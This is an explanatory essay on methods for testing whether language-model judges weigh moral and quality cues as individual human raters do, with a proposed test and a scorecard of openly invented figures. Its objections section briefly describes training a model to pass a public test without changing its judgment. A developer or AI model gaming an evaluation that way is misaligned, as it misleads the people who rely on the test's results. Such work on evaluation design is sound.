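A correlation with mean ratings doesn't show whether a model matches people closely enough, so several teams have designed tests that compare the model with individual raters. These tests are suited to their main purpose, deciding whether a model can replace paid raters. But a model can pass most of them even if it weighs cues in a way that no person does.

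### Can a model take a rater's place?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one rater at a time. For each item, they measure how far that person's rating and the model's rating are from everyone else's. If *m* people rated the item and *y* is the rating under comparison, its distance from the people other than person *j* is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq j}(y-x_{ik})^2}$$

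The test compares the model with one person at a time. Each one's score is the share of items on which it did at least as well as the other. The model beats the person if its score is reliably above the person's score minus an allowance for the model's lower cost (0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.2 for experts). A model that beats at least half of the people passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

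The averaging model from the wheel-nut example would pass easily. Suppose three people who consider only harm and three who consider only intention rate the cases from 1 (not bad) to 7 (very bad). The model gives a 4 to the forgetful mechanic whose customer crashes, although none of the six people do. The test leaves out one of the harm raters, who gave a 7. Two of the other five also gave a 7 and three gave a 1, so this person's distance from them is √(3 × 36/5), or about 4.6. The model's distance from the same five is 3, so it wins. It also wins when the neighbour's spite does no harm, and it ties when everyone agrees. Across a hundred such cases, it would beat all six people.

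Calderon and colleagues prove that, with numerical ratings, a model that gives every item its mean rating always gets a perfect score, because it is at least as close to the other raters as each left-out person is. That is reasonable if the raters are all estimating one right answer. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving minority labels more weight.

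A model can also pass by using the most common score. When three experts rated the factual consistency of news summaries, 89% of the scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly fives, did at least as well as an expert 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for other models. But across all four qualities of the summaries, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives rare scores more weight.

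#### Tests of group agreement

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* describes an equivalence test. The model replaces each rater in turn, and it passes if the group's agreement changes by no more than a small margin. The margin comes from the difference in agreement between two groups of people. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

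GPT-4o mini passed when it rated films as "an average movie watcher". Agreement among the 19 people was 0.199 with or without the model, and the test allowed a change of up to 0.025. The model failed on the truthfulness of political statements. Agreement hardly changed, from 0.098 to 0.100, but the results varied too much to rule out a larger change.

Replacing one person has little effect on agreement in a large group. Even replacing one of 43 people with random answers lowered agreement on the political statements only from 0.098 to 0.090. In a panel of ten harm raters and ten intention raters, replacing one person with the averaging model would raise alpha by about 0.015, which is within the margin for films.

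*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people rated different items. The test draws three human ratings of each item and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if agreement doesn't fall by more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. In the main experiment, models passed 71 of 201 tests, and agreement rose in 49 of those 71. The averaging model would also pass, because it would raise agreement (alpha) from 0.5 to 0.6.

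Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the test without matching a smaller group of raters. One of the two variants they propose repeats the test within each group. In the chatbot safety data from DICES, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. But this variant wouldn't separate harm raters from intention raters if both kinds were equally common in every demographic group.

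The other variant also fails a model that raises agreement too much. The averaging model would fail because its increase of 0.1 is twice the permitted amount. But if its ratings contained enough random error to bring agreement back to 0.5, the averaging model would pass despite having the wrong policy.

#### Gaps between models and people

The Bridge framework of Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, comes closer to comparing cue weights. It assumes that each chatbot answer has an underlying human score, *Z*ʰ, and that a model's score for the same answer is

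$$Z^{\text{model}} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma_1X_1+\gamma_2X_2+\dots$$

Each *X* is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and each *γ* measures how much the model's score changes with that feature when the human score stays the same. All six models tested scored longer answers lower than people's judgments would predict. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, the models also undervalued creative answers and overvalued bold text.

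Unlike a correlation, these results show which features a model treats differently from people. But Bridge has only one human score per answer, not a separate score from each person. For the averaging model, every *γ* would be zero, because its weights equal the panel's average. Maia Polo and colleagues also caution that the coefficients describe associations, because the study used existing answers and did not change one feature at a time.

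### Closer to people than people are to one another

The averaging model's policy correlates at 0.71 with every rater's. Raters' policies correlate with one another at only 0.50 on average, because half of the pairs correlate at 1 and half at 0. A test that passes any model that correlates with raters more than they correlate with one another would therefore pass the averaging model, even though no rater shares its policy.

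This result holds beyond the example. When people's ratings are equally spread out, the averaging model's similarity to them is the square root of their average similarity to one another, so the model matches people better than they match one another whenever their policies differ. Its relative advantage is greatest when they differ most, which is also when the average describes individuals worst.

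The remedy is to compare the whole pattern of similarities.

| Judge | Similarity with harm raters | Similarity with intention raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm rater | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| An intention rater | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The averaging model | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every person on the panel has close neighbours, meaning people who judge the cases very similarly, but the model doesn't. This can be measured by averaging each judge's similarity to the most similar tenth of the panel. The average is 1.00 for the people and 0.71 for the model. With real data, researchers should choose the neighbours using half of the cases and measure similarity on the other half, so that chance resemblances don't inflate the result.

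An averaging model can pass this comparison legitimately. If people's weights vary smoothly around the average, the model uses much the same weights as people near the middle, so it judges as they do.

### A test of cue weights

Most parts of a stricter test already exist. Slovic varied cues independently, Hoffman repeated cases, and Weller and Barkett fitted the same regression to an organisation's decisions and a model's. The test proposed here combines these parts, compares patterns of similarity and uses the numbers suggested below. It is not an established procedure.

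#### Cases

Four cues are enough for a first test of moral judgment: how much harm was done, whether the agent intended it, whether the victim was vulnerable and whether the act broke a promise. If each cue has two levels, there are 16 combinations. Writing four versions of each combination, spread evenly over different stories, gives 64 cases in which the cues are independent of each other.

The number of cases has to grow with the number of cues. If a person with consistency *R* rates *n* cases with *k* independent cues, two separate estimates of that person's policy will correlate at about

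$$\frac{R^2}{R^2 + k(1-R^2)/n}$$

At the typical consistency of 0.80, four cues and 64 cases give 0.97. With 16 cases the figure is 0.88, low enough for one person to look like two people with slightly different policies. With 64 cases and ten cues it is 0.92. Extra cues may also reduce *R* itself, since people judge less consistently when they have more cues to consider, according to research cited in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*

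#### People

A hundred people from a named population rate all 64 cases. A week later, they rate 16 of them again, one for each combination of cues, and then 32 new ones. At 20 seconds per rating, each person spends about 37 minutes in total. If a fifth of the population holds a policy, about 20 people on the panel should hold it, give or take four. Sixteen repeated cases are too few to measure one person's reliability precisely, but the whole panel provides 1,600 pairs of ratings.

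#### A policy for each person

Researchers then fit a policy to each person's ratings, with partial pooling across people. Partial pooling moves an uncertain estimate towards the group's average. If *b*ⱼ is person *j*'s estimated weight for a cue and *b̄* is the group's average weight, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde b_j = \lambda b_j + (1-\lambda)\bar b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

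Here *τ* is the standard deviation of people's true weights and *s* is the standard error of one person's estimate. Suppose *τ* is 0.2 on a scale where each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With 64 cases, *s* is about 0.075 and *λ* is 0.88, so the estimate depends mostly on the person's own ratings. With 16 cases, *λ* would be 0.64.

Pooling usually improves predictions, but it also makes people look more like the average, and so more like an averaging model. If a panel contains two camps, pooling pulls both towards a policy that neither holds. Researchers should first plot each person's weights, estimated separately, and if the weights form clusters, pool only within each cluster. They should also report the similarities calculated without pooling.

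#### The model

The model rates the same cases on the same scale, each in a fresh conversation, and is told to give its own judgment rather than predict the average. It should rate each case several times, with the facts in different orders, because irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers considerably. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026), models answered as 3,268 real adults from Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the positions of the proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices.

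People and the model should also answer separate questions about the facts, such as how much harm was done. When they disagree about a case, these answers help to show whether they saw different facts or weighed the same facts differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Among the 19 models without a severe bias towards the answer in one position, two models that preferred different answers overall still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The models' fitted weights for the attributes differed more, correlating at 0.61 on average between models but at 0.91 to 0.99 between separate halves of one model's data.

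#### Four separate results

Researchers should report level, spread, policy similarity (*G*) and consistency (*R*) separately, because a single score would not show which of these had failed, and the remedies differ. Chun suggests rescaling the scores of a model that responds to the right concerns too strongly or too weakly. If a model responds to the wrong concerns, Chun suggests fine-tuning it or giving it more evidence about the category in question.

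Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also report several measures separately, and no model did best on all of them. When Qwen3-32B imitated the Chilean participants, its choices revealed whether a participant was on the left or right 92.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people's real choices. But the model made the same choice as the person in only 52.3% of cases, barely above chance. On a map of preferences fitted to the choices, its imitations varied only 6% as much as the real participants.

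#### New stories and new people

The 32 new cases consist of eight unfamiliar stories, each in four versions. One version is the original, two each change a single cue, and the fourth changes an irrelevant detail, such as a name. Each cue changes four times across the eight stories. In half of the stories, harm and intention should conflict, as they do in accidents and failed attempts.

The fitted policies should predict how much each person's and the model's ratings change, and how each person's ratings differ from the group's mean for each item. If they can't, the differences between people's fitted policies are too small or too unstable to use as a standard for the model.

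A second panel of 100 people, recruited differently or from a different population, then repeats the whole task. If the model resembles only the first panel, any claim about its judgment should name that panel.

### A scorecard with invented figures

In this invented example, half of a panel weighs harm most and the other half weighs intention most, and everyone within each half has the same policy. The panel and a model rate how wrong each act is on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each cue adds to the rating.

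| Cue | Harm-minded half | Intention-minded half | Panel's average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Bad intention | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Vulnerable victim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Broken promise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scorecard below is calculated from these weights and a typical consistency of 0.80 for people and 0.98 for the model, except for the average ratings, which are made up separately.

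| Measure | Model | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the panel's mean ratings | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Level (average rating) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Spread (standard deviation across cases) | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| Consistency | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Average policy similarity with the panel | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Policy similarity with the nearest tenth | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rating of an accident minus rating of a failed attempt | 0.0 | 1.8 or −1.8 |

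The model's ratings follow the panel's averages much more closely than a typical person's do, and their overall level is nearly the same. Their spread matches that of the mean ratings (1.16) but not that of an individual's ratings. The model's ratings also resemble people's ratings more than people's ratings resemble one another.

The model doesn't weight the four cues as individuals do. Its policy similarity with the people most like it is only 0.84, and a rule that weighted all four cues equally would reach 0.80. The model rates accidents and failed attempts as equally wrong, which nobody in the panel does. It also gives a victim's vulnerability a quarter of the weight that everyone in the panel does, an error that averaging can't explain. In a second panel where 80% of people weigh intention most, the model's correlation with the mean ratings would fall only to 0.89, so repeating the usual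 test on new people would hardly reveal the problem.

These results justify using the model to predict this panel's average ratings on similar cases, but not to vote on behalf of any individual member. If the model had failed only on level or spread, simply rescaling its ratings could have fixed the problem. If its policy had closely matched those of the nearest tenth of the panel on each cue, we could say that it weighed these four cues as those people do. Success on the new stories would extend that claim to unfamiliar cases with the same cues, and success with the second panel would extend it to people recruited differently. None of these results would show that the model reaches its ratings by the same steps as a person.

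If the model's consistency were low, researchers would have to check whether its repeated ratings followed a stable policy before drawing any conclusion from *G*.

### Objections

The test costs more than collecting mean ratings, but it is still affordable. Two panels of 100 people would spend about 125 hours on it, which at $15 an hour comes to less than $2,000. Dillion and colleagues recruited more than three times as many people for their 2026 study of averages. Someone who wants a model to follow a single standard may need even less data. Cao and colleagues kept models' attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights for those judgments from labelled examples. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, accuracy levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. One person could make that many short judgments in an hour or two. However, accurate predictions don't guarantee that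 the learned weights are accurate.

Some of the invented cases will seem strange, so people should rate how plausible each one is, and researchers can rewrite the least plausible. Researchers can also have people and the model rate some real cases, such as reports of medical errors, and check whether the policies inferred from the invented cases predict those ratings. Real cases alone aren't enough, because their cues are correlated.

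No list of cues is complete. In the study by Cao and colleagues, when two models agreed on every attribute that both had judged clearly, and there were at least 20 of these, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. They may have weighed the attributes differently or responded to something that wasn't on the list. Because the 64 cases vary the four chosen cues independently, omitting a feature that is balanced across the stories won't distort the cues' weights, but it can still hide a similarity or a difference between judges. The repeated cases help detect such a feature because they show whether a person's ratings are more repeatable than the fitted policy can explain. If they are, *C* in the two-judge equation shows whether the model responds to the same thing.

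A weighted sum also misses cases where the effect of one cue depends on another. Because the 64 cases contain every combination of the four cues, researchers can add an interaction term to the regression for each of the six pairs. Even with ten terms instead of four, two estimates of the same policy would still correlate at about 0.92.

Training to the test is harder to prevent, because once the cases are public, a developer can train a model to give the right ratings without changing how it judges anything else. Even without cheating, better scores needn't mean better weights. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a list of the six most important attributes for each dataset, its choices became more accurate but its fitted weights moved further from the target. In the credit study by Weller and Barkett, Grok 4.1 Fast's approval rate rose from 37.5% to 99.5% after it received information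 that it was approving too few applicants compared with the lender.

A model that has learned a group's weights shares them if it also applies them to stories it has never seen. Training on people's judgments is therefore not in itself a reason to discount a result. Testers could recognise this kind of success more easily if they kept the new stories secret and replaced them after each use.
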